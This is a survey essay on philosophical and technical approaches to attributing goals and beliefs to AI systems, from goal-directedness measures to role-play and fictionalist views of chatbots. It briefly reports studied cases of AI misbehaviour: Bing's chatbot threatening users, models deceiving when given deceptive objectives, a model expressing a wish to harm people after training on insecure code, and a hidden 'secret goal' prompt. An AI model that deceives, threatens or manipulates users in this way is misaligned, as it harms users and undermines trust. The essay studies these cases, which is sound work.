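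The results depend heavily on the list of hypotheses. The triangle that changed direction counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. Without goal switching, the surprise under the agent hypotheses rises from 44 bits to 133, and the triangle looks like a device. For the random triangle, both kinds of hypothesis did worse than simply assigning every move a probability of 1/4, which would have given 200 bits of surprise. The calculation still gave a 92 per cent probability that this triangle was a device, because it assumed that everything must be either an agent or a device.

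For systems in general, Orseau and colleagues suggested giving shorter descriptions more weight, an idea close to Dennett's account of real patterns. They considered the thermostat a borderline case because "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally short. A mechanical description of the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would be a vast list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is only a few words. As with a chess computer, though, someone can use the goal to predict a move only if they can find the good moves. Orseau and colleagues faced a version of this problem, since everything may start to look like an agent if computing time counts against devices but not against agents. They proposed a penalty on the agent side to compensate.

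### A robot that keeps going right

A small example makes the arithmetic visible. A robot can move up, down, left or right, and its charging point is somewhere to its right. It makes ten moves, nine to the right and one up. On the goal hypothesis, it moves towards the charging point with a probability of 0.85 and in each other direction with a probability of 0.05. The rival hypothesis is that it always goes right, whatever is there, apart from rare errors. That gives right a probability of 0.97 and each other direction 0.01. The ten moves then have these probabilities:

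- Goal: 0.85⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.0116
- Always right: 0.97⁹ × 0.01 ≈ 0.0076

The moves favour the goal hypothesis over "always right" by about 1.5 to 1, which makes it about 60 per cent likely if the two started at even odds. This small lead has nothing to do with goals, because both hypotheses predict that the robot will go right. The goal hypothesis leads only because it allows for more errors, so the one move up counts less against it. If that move had also been to the right, the odds would have been 3.7 to 1 in favour of "always right".

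Now somebody moves the charging point to the robot's left. If the robot makes nine of its next ten moves to the left and one up, the goal hypothesis gives these moves the same probability as before, 0.0116. "Always right" gives them 0.01¹⁰, so the goal hypothesis is now ahead by more than a billion billion to one. If the robot instead makes nine more moves to the right and one up, "always right" leads by about 50 billion to one over the twenty moves.

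The robot's same first ten moves would also have looked more decisive if we had chosen a weaker rival hypothesis. Suppose the rival is a fixed habit of unknown direction, which we have to learn from the moves, as Orseau and colleagues did with their devices. The moves then favor the goal hypothesis by 33 to 1, or by about 8 to 1 if we are also unsure which of the four directions the goal lies in.

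Moving the charging point does not rule out every other explanation either. If the charging point has a lamp on it, the rule "move towards the light" predicts all twenty moves just as well as the goal does. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to move the lamp and leave the charging point where it is.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, defined agents by how they respond to experiments like moving the charging point. Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, as if it wanted to stop the water. But the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues objected that a comparison like that of Orseau and colleagues considers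 only what a system does, and so could wrongly classify the rock as an agent. They also pointed out that when a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is too simple for any goal to describe it more briefly.

In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slips in the opposite direction to the one it chose. Going right therefore gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time, and going left 30 per cent. If experimenters put the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left once it has had enough trials to find this out. If they leave the cheese mostly on the right but make the ice so bad that the mouse slips three times in four, it should also go left, in order to end up on the right.

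Experiments can also show which things the mouse wants for their own sake. If it stops adjusting to the ice once its final position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, it cared about that position only as a way to get cheese.

McCarthy's thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. The torpedo of Rosenblueth and colleagues corrects its own errors, but it would fail too, because it would steer further and further off course if its rudder were connected backwards. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, they say that the process of training a program by trial and error adapts, but the finished program, which no longer learns, usually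 does not. A chess program that looks ahead using a stored copy of the rules might do better, since it would choose different moves if someone changed those rules.

This can matter in practice. Some researchers had suggested that a system for recommending articles would have no incentive to change its users' opinions if its designers rewarded it for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues noticed that the incentive depends on where the model comes from. If the designers train the model on records of past users, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predicted clicks and therefore the recommendations. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the system would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

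*Discovering Agents* guarantees a correct answer only under strong assumptions. The experimenters must be able to change each part of the situation, and the agent must find out about the changes and always respond in the best way. If a mouse wants cheese but never notices that the cheese has moved, the test will count it as no more an agent than a rock. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) still adopted the basic definition for what it called functional agency, which it kept separate from consciousness.

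### How much better than guessing

The definition sorts things into agents and everything else. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues instead treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree, which they thought was closer to Dennett's view. They also objected that Kenton and colleagues' method can give different answers for essentially the same situation, depending on how someone draws the causal diagram. MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal.

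To calculate it, we first have to turn the goal into predictions. A goal alone does not determine how skilfully a system will pursue it, so MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of skill. For a single choice, the predicted probability that the system chooses *d* in the situation *s* is

*q*(*d* | *s*) = exp(*β* *U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(*β* *U*(*d′*, *s*))

Here *U*(*d*, *s*) is how well the choice serves the goal on average, the sum runs over all the options *d′*, and *β* is the level of skill. When *β* is zero, every option is equally likely, and as *β* grows, the best option becomes almost certain. Many ways of behaving would achieve the same average success, and this formula picks the most random of them, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the skill. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is then

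MEG = max E[ Σ ( log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's choices, *n* is the number of options at each choice, E is the average over what the system actually does, and "max" means that we use the *β* that predicts best. For a series of choices, *U* also has to include what the system can expect later.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, there is no ice, and the mouse can tell where the cheese is. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 in natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always goes away from it also scores 1 bit, because *β* can be negative and consistent avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent approach. A mouse that always goes right scores zero.

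But if the cheese were always on the right, the mouse that always goes right would score the full bit. The measure compares the goal only with guessing, not with a fixed habit, so on the robot's first ten moves a machine that ignored the charging point would get a high score. The robot's designer has to vary the charging point's position before the score can rule this out.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a forty-square grid beside a cliff, where gusts of wind can push it towards the edge. As they made its behaviour more random, its score for the goal, measured in natural logarithms, fell from 2.4 to almost nothing. They then made the goal easier for agents that acted perfectly by enlarging the target area. They also had a computer search for the goal that best predicted the behaviour.

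| Size setting of the target area | Score for the actual goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual goal mostly falls as the goal gets easier, though it rises slightly at the end. When many ways of behaving reach a goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was trying to. The score for the best goal found stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the target. Assuming that it wants to reach those few squares therefore predicts its movements better than assuming that it wants the goal the experimenters gave it. The search can miss the best goal, which would explain why the best goal found scores lower than the actual goal in the first row.

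The measure can become useless if any goal is allowed. If a system always does the same thing in the same situation, the goal of doing exactly that predicts its behaviour perfectly, just as the wish to stay put predicts the lectern's. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about the results of actions, and they warn that we would learn little from scoring a language model on the text it produces.

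In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) allow an observer to attribute any combination of a goal and a supposed environment to a system, as long as the system's behaviour would be the best way to reach that goal in that environment. They proved that every system has at least one such description, and usually several, so the fact that a system can be described in this way means little. Some of these descriptions are trivial, such as one that places the system in a world where nothing it does affects its success. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a more demanding check, in which the observer also examines whether the changes inside a system are consistent with its having beliefs about what it cannot see and acting on them.

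### Moving the goal for a language model

By 2026 researchers were applying the same ideas to language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate small text mazes one move at a time. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or mirrored a maze or swapped the start and the goal, whereas a model with a habit of going right would have failed.

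Arghal and colleagues also put a key in some of the mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Someone who supposed only that the model wanted to reach the goal would almost always have predicted where it ended up, but would sometimes have been wrong about the route. They scored the model by how often it made an optimal move. Unlike Orseau and colleagues, they did not ask whether a simpler rule would have predicted its moves equally well.

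A low score can also mean that a system is unable to reach its goal. To account for this, Everitt and colleagues in 2025 first measured what a language model could do, then how fully it used those abilities to pursue a given goal. According to Arghal and colleagues, the two were measurably different.

*Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, defends its own wording by arguing that if we infer an agent's goal from the first half of a run, we can forecast the second half far better than we could without it. Such forecasts are good evidence, but their strength depends on what method the forecaster would otherwise have used. An agent that has spent half a run searching files may well keep searching them, and a forecaster can predict that without inferring a goal. *Trilemma* is more cautious about beliefs, acknowledging that it is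 often hard to establish whether an agent holds a specific belief at a given moment.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) rates an agent on how it handles context, past interactions, different kinds of input, changes of plan and knowledge of its own state, and treats low ratings as a sign that the intentional stance will predict its behavior poorly. A chess program would presumably get low ratings on several of these, yet chess players routinely predict such programs' moves from their goals. The ratings might help us choose which systems to examine first, but we would still need to check how well the intentional stance predicts what each system does.

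### Which goal, and whose

Predictions that succeed in one environment may fail in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that, when the environment changes in certain ways, the same past behaviour can be compatible with opposite preferences between two decisions. For example, the robot's first ten moves fit both a robot that will turn left when the charging point moves and one that will not.

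Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticised the measure of MacDermott and colleagues using variations on the mouse example. If the maze contains no cheese, the mouse scores zero however it behaves, because nothing it does can affect whether it gets any. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as a virtue. But a mouse may well search for cheese that isn't there, just as Perry's man hunts for a missing pin. To count this search as goal-directed, we would have to score the mouse on the maze it believes it is in, so we would first need to know its beliefs.

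Rajcic and Søgaard also asked how precisely to state the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. Offering it bread could distinguish some of these goals, but there is always a more detailed goal that the experiments so far have not ruled out. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

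They concluded that such a score describes how well a model fits a system, and is not an objective property of the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, likewise argue that we can measure agency only relative to a frame of reference. The scores are still not arbitrary, because two people who agree on the possible goals, the rival rules and the environments will calculate the same odds for the robot. But a report that calls a system "goal-directed" without giving these choices leaves out most of the result.

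A goal that predicts a system's behaviour well may still not be the system's own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) considers language models that deceive after someone has given them an objective that calls for it. Their behaviour is compatible with the objective having come entirely from outside, and according to the paper, no known experiment on deception has shown otherwise. Where the objective came from makes no difference to predicting the model's next move, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the model will do once the instruction is gone.

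*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that systems that behave alike can work very differently, so looking inside them might help, though it is not easy. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. Arghal and colleagues had more success, recovering a rough map of the maze from their language model's internal activity. But a map that an experimenter can read is still only a candidate for a belief, and Searle would have made the same objection to it as to the symbols in his room. Scores based on behaviour do not address that objection.

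## Chatbot talk as role play or make-believe, 2022 to 2026

Some philosophers and AI researchers think we can say that a chatbot believes or wants something without settling whether anything inside it is a belief or a desire, as long as we treat the chatbot as a character in a performance or a story.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan had no objection to someone saying that their phone thinks it is in the car park. He thought such remarks harmless because nobody takes them seriously enough to tell a mail server to try harder. But that kind of instruction can work with a language model. Researchers had found that models did better on reasoning tasks when told to "think step by step", and Shanahan warned that this makes it much harder to remember that one is using a figure of speech.

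In Shanahan's example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She then asks BOT, an imaginary program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Bob knows that Alice is asking, wants to tell her something, and could consult a map if she doubted him. BOT adds Alice's question to a hidden script that introduces a conversation between a human and "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent" and gives a few sample questions and answers. The language model then supplies the words most likely to come next.

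In Shanahan's view, the model by itself does not know where Burundi is. At most it knows which words tend to follow which. A person can likewise expect "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle", even though "twinkle twinkle little" states nothing that anyone could know. He thought it made more sense to ask whether the whole program, including the part that manages the conversation, had beliefs. His answer was still no for a program as simple as BOT, because it could not check what it said against the world.

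In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) replied to readers who took him to mean that no chatbot could ever believe anything. He said he had been writing about when to use the word "belief". We learned to use the word for creatures that can walk over to a pot, see whether it is full of water and change what they say accordingly. A program that only exchanges text is far from such a creature. One that can take in images, search the web or run code is closer, and one that controls a robot is closer still. By this standard, his original warning applies less to today's assistants than to BOT.

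### Playing a part without choosing one

Avoiding mental words altogether is awkward. Shanahan gave the example of describing how ChatGPT's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, "predispose it to emit the string XYZ". *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggested saying instead that a chatbot plays a character, and that the beliefs and goals belong to the character.

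The hidden script describes the part, and the model continues the text as such a person would. But the conversation becomes part of the text too, and can outweigh the script. In February 2023, users reported that the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine had threatened them or declared its love. Fiction is full of rejected lovers, so once a conversation reads like a love triangle, the model is likely to continue with a rejected lover's lines. Shanahan and colleagues thought these users had not uncovered what the chatbot really wanted, because it is "role-play all the way down", with no performer behind the parts that has wishes of its own.

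An actor usually knows who he is playing before he goes on stage, but a language model need not settle on one character. Shanahan and colleagues thought of a chatbot as playing a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a chatbot says it has thought of an object, and its answers establish that the object is alive, can fly and is smaller than a cat. The player gives up, and the chatbot says it was a robin. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may say it was a bee. Both fit the earlier answers, and the program had picked neither at the start. Someone who took it literally that the chatbot had a robin in mind would have expected "robin" every time. A program could keep its answer fixed by recording an object where the player can't see it.

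They also used role play to explain false statements. A person who says something false may be making it up, honestly mistaken or lying, and we usually distinguish these by what the person believes and intends. They applied the same distinctions to the character, and suggested how to tell the cases apart:

- If the chatbot is making something up, its answer will vary widely when we generate it again and again.
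- If the character is honestly mistaken, the answer will stay much the same. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may keep saying that France are the champions, as a well-informed person would have said in 2018.
- If the character is lying, the answer may also stay the same, but it will depend on the listener. A dishonest car dealer will lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. Someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can catch the lie.

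These tests are useful, but they do not show that the role-play account is correct, because someone who thought the chatbot itself was mistaken or lying would run the same tests and expect the same results. Shanahan and colleagues were also writing about base models, and said it was unclear how well their account would fit models trained further to act as assistants.

### How a meaningless answer can tell us something

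The philosopher Fintan Mallory is more interested in what the user is pretending. His *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) begins with a puzzle. Almost every major theory of meaning implies that a chatbot's output means nothing. Some theories require speakers to intend to communicate. Others require them to follow social conventions they could have broken, or require the right kind of causal link between their words and what those words refer to. Mallory argues that today's chatbots do not meet these requirements. Yet a person who asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has clearly learned something.

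Mallory's solution uses the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. When children agree that the floor is lava, the carpet becomes a prop, a real object whose properties determine what the players should imagine. A prop does not have to be made for the game. Walton imagined finding cracks in a rock that happened to spell out a story about three bears, and thought we could enjoy it much as we enjoy any other story. Mallory sees a chatbot's text similarly, as literally meaningless but "fictionally meaningful", because users should imagine that a character has said it.

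People usually play such games for the sake of the story, but they can also pretend in order to learn about the real world. Walton called this prop-oriented make-believe. If someone tells us that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we pretend for a moment that Italy is a boot, and learn where the town is.

On Mallory's account, the user learns the capital of Burkina Faso as follows:

1. She speaks to her phone. Literally, she makes sounds that set a program running. In the game, she asks Siri a question.
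2. The phone produces the sound "Ouagadougou". Literally, this means nothing, because nobody is using it to tell her anything.
3. The sound is a prop. Given her question and the ordinary rules of language, it makes it true in the game that Siri has told her the capital is Ouagadougou.
4. She takes this claim out of the game. She drops the pretence that somebody spoke, and keeps the part that answers her question.
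5. Whether she now knows the answer depends on how the program works. If it reliably finds correct answers, she can rely on it as she would rely on a calculator.

The fifth step distinguishes Siri from a Ouija board, which players use to spell out messages they pretend come from a spirit. The first four steps can be the same for both. They would also be the same if Siri had bad data and said "Bobo-Dioulasso", another city in Burkina Faso.

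Some claims a chatbot makes in role play should be taken as true only within the story. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had one of them run a vending machine business in its offices. The model said it would deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The shopkeeper in the story does wear a tie, but a customer who took the claim literally would be waiting for somebody who does not exist.

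*Chatting with Bots* (2024) objects that Mallory's account overlooks the differences between an advanced chatbot and a calculator. Mallory does treat both as props in the same sort of game, but he replies that better technology produces more convincing characters, just as characters in modern computer games are more lifelike than Pac-Man without being any more real. This explains why newer chatbots seem more like people, but not why they can answer many more questions correctly, which is a matter for the fifth step. Mallory offers no general theory of that step because chatbots work in different ways.

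One can also reject the second step. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that even new text from a language model may inherit its meaning from the human writing it was trained on. This resembles what Searle called derived intentionality. If they are right, "Ouagadougou" literally refers to the city, and the user has to pretend only that there is a speaker.

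### What remains when we stop pretending

Mallory's account works well for "Siri says that the film is on at eight", because we can leave out Siri and still have a statement about the film. It is harder to say what statement is left if we do the same with "the chatbot wants to please me". A fictionalist could answer that the speaker is predicting something, perhaps that the program will praise whatever she shows it. That prediction can be right or wrong even if the program wants nothing.

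The same problem is more serious for people who think that human beliefs and desires are also a kind of make-believe. The philosopher Adam Toon has proposed that talk about mental states is a pretence, useful for describing people and their behaviour. Ross, in *Mental Fictionalism*, asks what someone would be asserting when she says that Sergio feels happy when he helps others. No obvious statement without mental words captures it. Ross suggests that Toon could compare minds to magic in fantasy games, where players can agree on what a wand does even if no one can say how it works. Ross still doubts that the theory's advantages outweigh its drawbacks.

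Toon's kind of theory also has to explain who is doing the pretending, since pretending seems to require a mind and the theory says that minds are only something we pretend to have. A fictionalist about chatbots doesn't have this problem, because she can say that people really have beliefs and use some of them to pretend that chatbots do too.

### Feelings for a character

Mallory argues mainly against the view that people who treat a chatbot as a speaker must be deluded. The usual evidence for that view comes from ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that even a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

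Mallory doubts this. If the secretary had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching the computer off at night. He finds it more likely that she wanted privacy while typing about personal matters, and was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. Mallory admits that, unlike Weizenbaum, he was not there.

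The philosopher Tom Roberts has made a similar point about current chatbots, in work described in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*. People confide in these programs and become fond of them, but have few qualms about erasing the programs' memories and do not worry that they get lonely between conversations. This makes sense if users are pretending, just as readers do not worry about a character while the book is closed.

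Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, quote users who describe themselves in this way. One, who had talked to a chatbot imitating someone who had died, said "I just wanted to pretend it was really him". A woman called Ayrin, who had set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend named Leo, said she did not believe he was real but that "the effects that he has on my life are real". Voinea and colleagues also point out that the reader of a novel cannot change what happens to the hero, whereas Ayrin and ChatGPT made up Leo together. She gave him his personality, and ChatGPT added that he had two other lovers.

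Some people pretend, as these quotations show, but others plainly do not. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, and sought legal representation for it. Mallory accepts that people are sometimes deluded, and argues only that they need not be. Finding out how many users believe what they say about chatbots requires surveys.

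### Products that discourage pretending

Someone who knows that a chatbot is a fiction may still find it hard to treat it as one. Shevlin calls an attribution of mental states ironic if the speaker does not mean it literally. Readers can easily keep this ironic distance from a novel, but developers often design companion chatbots to break it down, by having them speak in the first person, use emotional language and build a relationship with the user. Users have to keep suppressing the reactions that the product is meant to produce. Shevlin therefore doubts that most people could follow the advice to treat chatbots as mere role players.

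One reply is that developers should change the product. Fisher argues in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* that they should make clear to users that an AI agent is a fictional individual. Character.AI, which offers chatbot characters, already warns users that everything its characters say is made up. Such a warning may help, but the rest of the conversation can weaken its effect. A fictionalist can also reply that Shevlin's objection concerns what people are able to do, and that if it is false that the chatbot loves its user, it stays false when the user forgets that she is pretending.

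Treating a chatbot's talk as make-believe would not make the chatbot safe. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, argue that the make-believe account offers insights but does not resolve ethical concerns such as emotional dependency and exploitation. Stories can harm people even when they know the stories are invented. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports that more young men were killing themselves, as the novel's hero does. Voinea and colleagues think that AI companies bear more responsibility than a novelist, because they can monitor how people use a chatbot and change it after its release. A chatbot may also be able to send emails or make payments. Shanahan and colleagues remark that a user tricked into sending real money would take little comfort in learning that the program was only playing a role.

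Roberts warns that a friendly character may persuade people to believe false things. In terms of Mallory's steps, the user takes a claim out of the game because she likes the character who made it, without asking whether the program is reliable. She would probably still end up with a true belief if she asked Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso, but she might not if she asked a companion chatbot for medical advice.

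### Why do predictions from a fiction come true?

More recent work treats the assistant itself as a character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a language model has to take account of what each character knows and wants. Marks et al. think the model does much the same when it writes the assistant's side of a conversation. So we can sensibly talk about the assistant's goals, as we can about David's, even if it would be risky to ascribe goals to the model.

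*Fictionalism about Personas*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares three views of chatbot personas. Realists say the model actually has the persona's mental states, simulationists say it simulates the persona, and fictionalists say the persona is a fictional character that the model generates. The paper argues that realists cannot explain how training would produce such mental states, and that simulationism, taken literally, raises difficult conceptual questions, such as what is being simulated when the persona never existed. The paper recommends that researchers who look inside models distinguish the properties of a model from those of its characters. For example, signs of greed inside a model that is writing about a greedy banker may reflect only the banker's character.

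Some realists would reply that their view doesn't require training to produce anything so mysterious. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the characters really have minds because we can predict them efficiently and accurately by ascribing mental states to them. This applies Dennett's idea of a real pattern to the character, so the dispute is again partly about what it takes to have a belief.

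But fictionalists still need to explain why the predictions succeed. When an improvising actor plays an angry man, the character shouts because the actor intends to portray anger. Similarly, novels make sense because their authors know how people think. Shevlin asks what takes the place of the actor or author if nothing behind the chatbot has beliefs or intentions, and considers three answers.

The first view is that the beliefs and intentions expressed in a chatbot's talk were those of the people who wrote its training text. Shevlin compares this to exquisite corpse, a game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result usually makes sense, although nobody planned it. This view fits base models, which drift from one voice to another, but it is less convincing for an assistant that keeps the same character through a long conversation.

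The second answer is that further training produces this steadiness. Marks and colleagues think that such training mostly selects and refines a character the model could already write. Their evidence includes a model that began to express a desire to harm people after researchers trained it to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests. This did not happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. We could have predicted both results by asking what sort of person would write such code. Someone who secretly puts insecure code in a customer's program is probably malicious, but someone who writes it on request is only following instructions.

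Shevlin thinks that training is not a full explanation. Assistants take in new information, search the web and cooperate with one another, and nobody could have written all of that into their character beforehand. The third answer is that the predictions succeed because the model has real internal states that work somewhat like beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions for having internal representations. Marks and colleagues report that models represent the assistant in the same way as other characters in their training text. When researchers activated internal features associated with secrecy or sarcasm, the assistant became secretive or sarcastic.

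These experiments are good evidence that states inside the model produce the assistant's behaviour, but they do not settle whether those states belong to the model or only to a character it plays. A novelist needs a detailed idea of a murderer's plans to write about him, but need not want to kill anyone. The comparison with a novelist is weaker when the system acts. If an assistant tries to book a flight to Boston and finds it full, the same internal state may lead it both to write "that flight is full" and to book a different one. A novelist who writes that a flight is full can still buy a ticket for it, because she has her own beliefs as well as her character's. If the assistant has no second set of beliefs, there is much less reason to insist that the beliefs it acts on belong only to a character. Shevlin argues on similar grounds that language models may be minimal cognitive agents.

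All three answers could be partly right, but they suggest different places where predictions might fail. If predictions succeed mainly because of the training text, we should be most careful in situations that people have rarely written about. If they succeed mainly because of further training, we should watch for conversations that pull the model away from its usual character. If there is an actor behind the character with goals of its own, predictions may fail when those goals differ from the character's.

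Marks and colleagues do not rule out that the model has goals of its own, apart from those of the characters it plays. They describe one extreme view on which the model is an alien creature that plays the assistant for its own reasons, and another on which it is more like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no goals of its own. Asking the model is a poor way to find out. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued by saying that the goal was to make paperclips. That is a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's further training had encouraged such a goal. The model was probably playing another character. A goal that kept influencing the model's behavior, whichever character it was playing, would be better evidence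 that the model has goals of its own.

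## Inflationists and deflationists on language models, 2024 to 2026

Fictionalists do not mind people saying that a chatbot knows the answer, as long as they do not mean it literally. Deflationists about language models, whose best-known arguments are older than ChatGPT, think that people should not say it at all.

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot connect words to the world. In their main thought experiment, which Goldstein and Levinstein retell, two people on separate islands talk over a telegraph cable while a highly intelligent octopus listens in. The octopus has never seen a tree, but it learns which words tend to surround "tree" and can imitate one of the speakers well. Then one speaker invents a catapult and tells the other about it. Bender and Koller held that the octopus could not understand what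 a catapult is or predict how it works, because it has had access only to the form of the messages.

A year later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text expresses no intention to communicate and is not based on any model of the world or of the reader. One reason they gave was that "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". In their view, any sense the text seems to make comes from the reader. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, although the ant has never seen Churchill and is not drawing anyone.

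*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* uses ambiguous words to argue for a similar conclusion. A speaker who says "bat" may mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on the belief she intends to express. According to the paper, language models lack the intentions that would give their words meaning.

Popular writers often make the deflationist case more briefly. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, for example, called a language model "just a statistical algorithm" that "does not think or consider".

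Grzankowski and colleagues divide the arguments they examine into those that start from a model's mistakes and those that start from how developers trained it or how it works.

### When a model fails an easy question

Suppose a student does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor will begin to wonder whether he cheated, or had memorised questions that she used more than once. Deflationists reason about language models in the same way, and Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy:

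1. If a model has a certain ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. There is a task of this type on which the model fails.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes.

A failure should only lower our confidence, and how far depends on what else could explain it. Linguists distinguish competence, the knowledge or ability someone has, from performance, what the person does with it on a given occasion. A tired speaker may garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply this distinction to language models, which may also fail because a task makes an extra demand unrelated to the ability in question.

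The standard example is miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry", a mistake language models became known for. A model that receives the word as a few tokens has no direct access to its letters, so Grzankowski and colleagues think the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that a model cannot count if the tokens hide the letters. Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds are even that a model can count, and that it would get a given word wrong 5 per cent of the time if it can and 60 per cent of the time if it cannot. A wrong answer then makes the odds 12 to 1 that the model cannot count. But if the tokens hide the letters so well that even a model that can count would be wrong half the time, the same answer makes the odds only 1.2 to 1.

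This kind of excuse needs testing, or it could excuse any failure. We could test this one by putting spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. If the model still miscounted, tokenization would no longer excuse the error.

People also make mistakes that do not show they lack an ability. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and early or small language models often gave the same answer. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who sees his injured son says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave the same answer to altered versions in which the mother had died, or which stressed that the surgeon was a man. One user concluded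 that AI was still at the stage of "pure regurgitation". Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the familiar question brought up a learned answer too quickly, as happens to people in the Moses illusion.

They also point to experiments on false memory. People who study a list containing "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often confidently but wrongly report that it included "sleep". A language model that invents a plausible reference may be making a related error, by producing what usually goes with the surrounding text.

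These parallels make it harder to argue from a single blunder that the models lack an ability, but they do not show that the models have it. Grzankowski and colleagues admit that people may be less prone than models to the mistake about the surgeon. It also matters how a model responds to correction. Someone who has fallen for the Moses question sees the mistake as soon as anyone mentions Noah. If a model repeats its answer about the surgeon after being told to reread the riddle, the comparison with a hasty person is less convincing.

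Some critics go further and conclude from such mistakes that the model has no mind at all. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this the performance-existence fallacy. Young children give irrelevant answers, make things up and walk away mid-conversation, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts and desires. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans must be mindless for failing to remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

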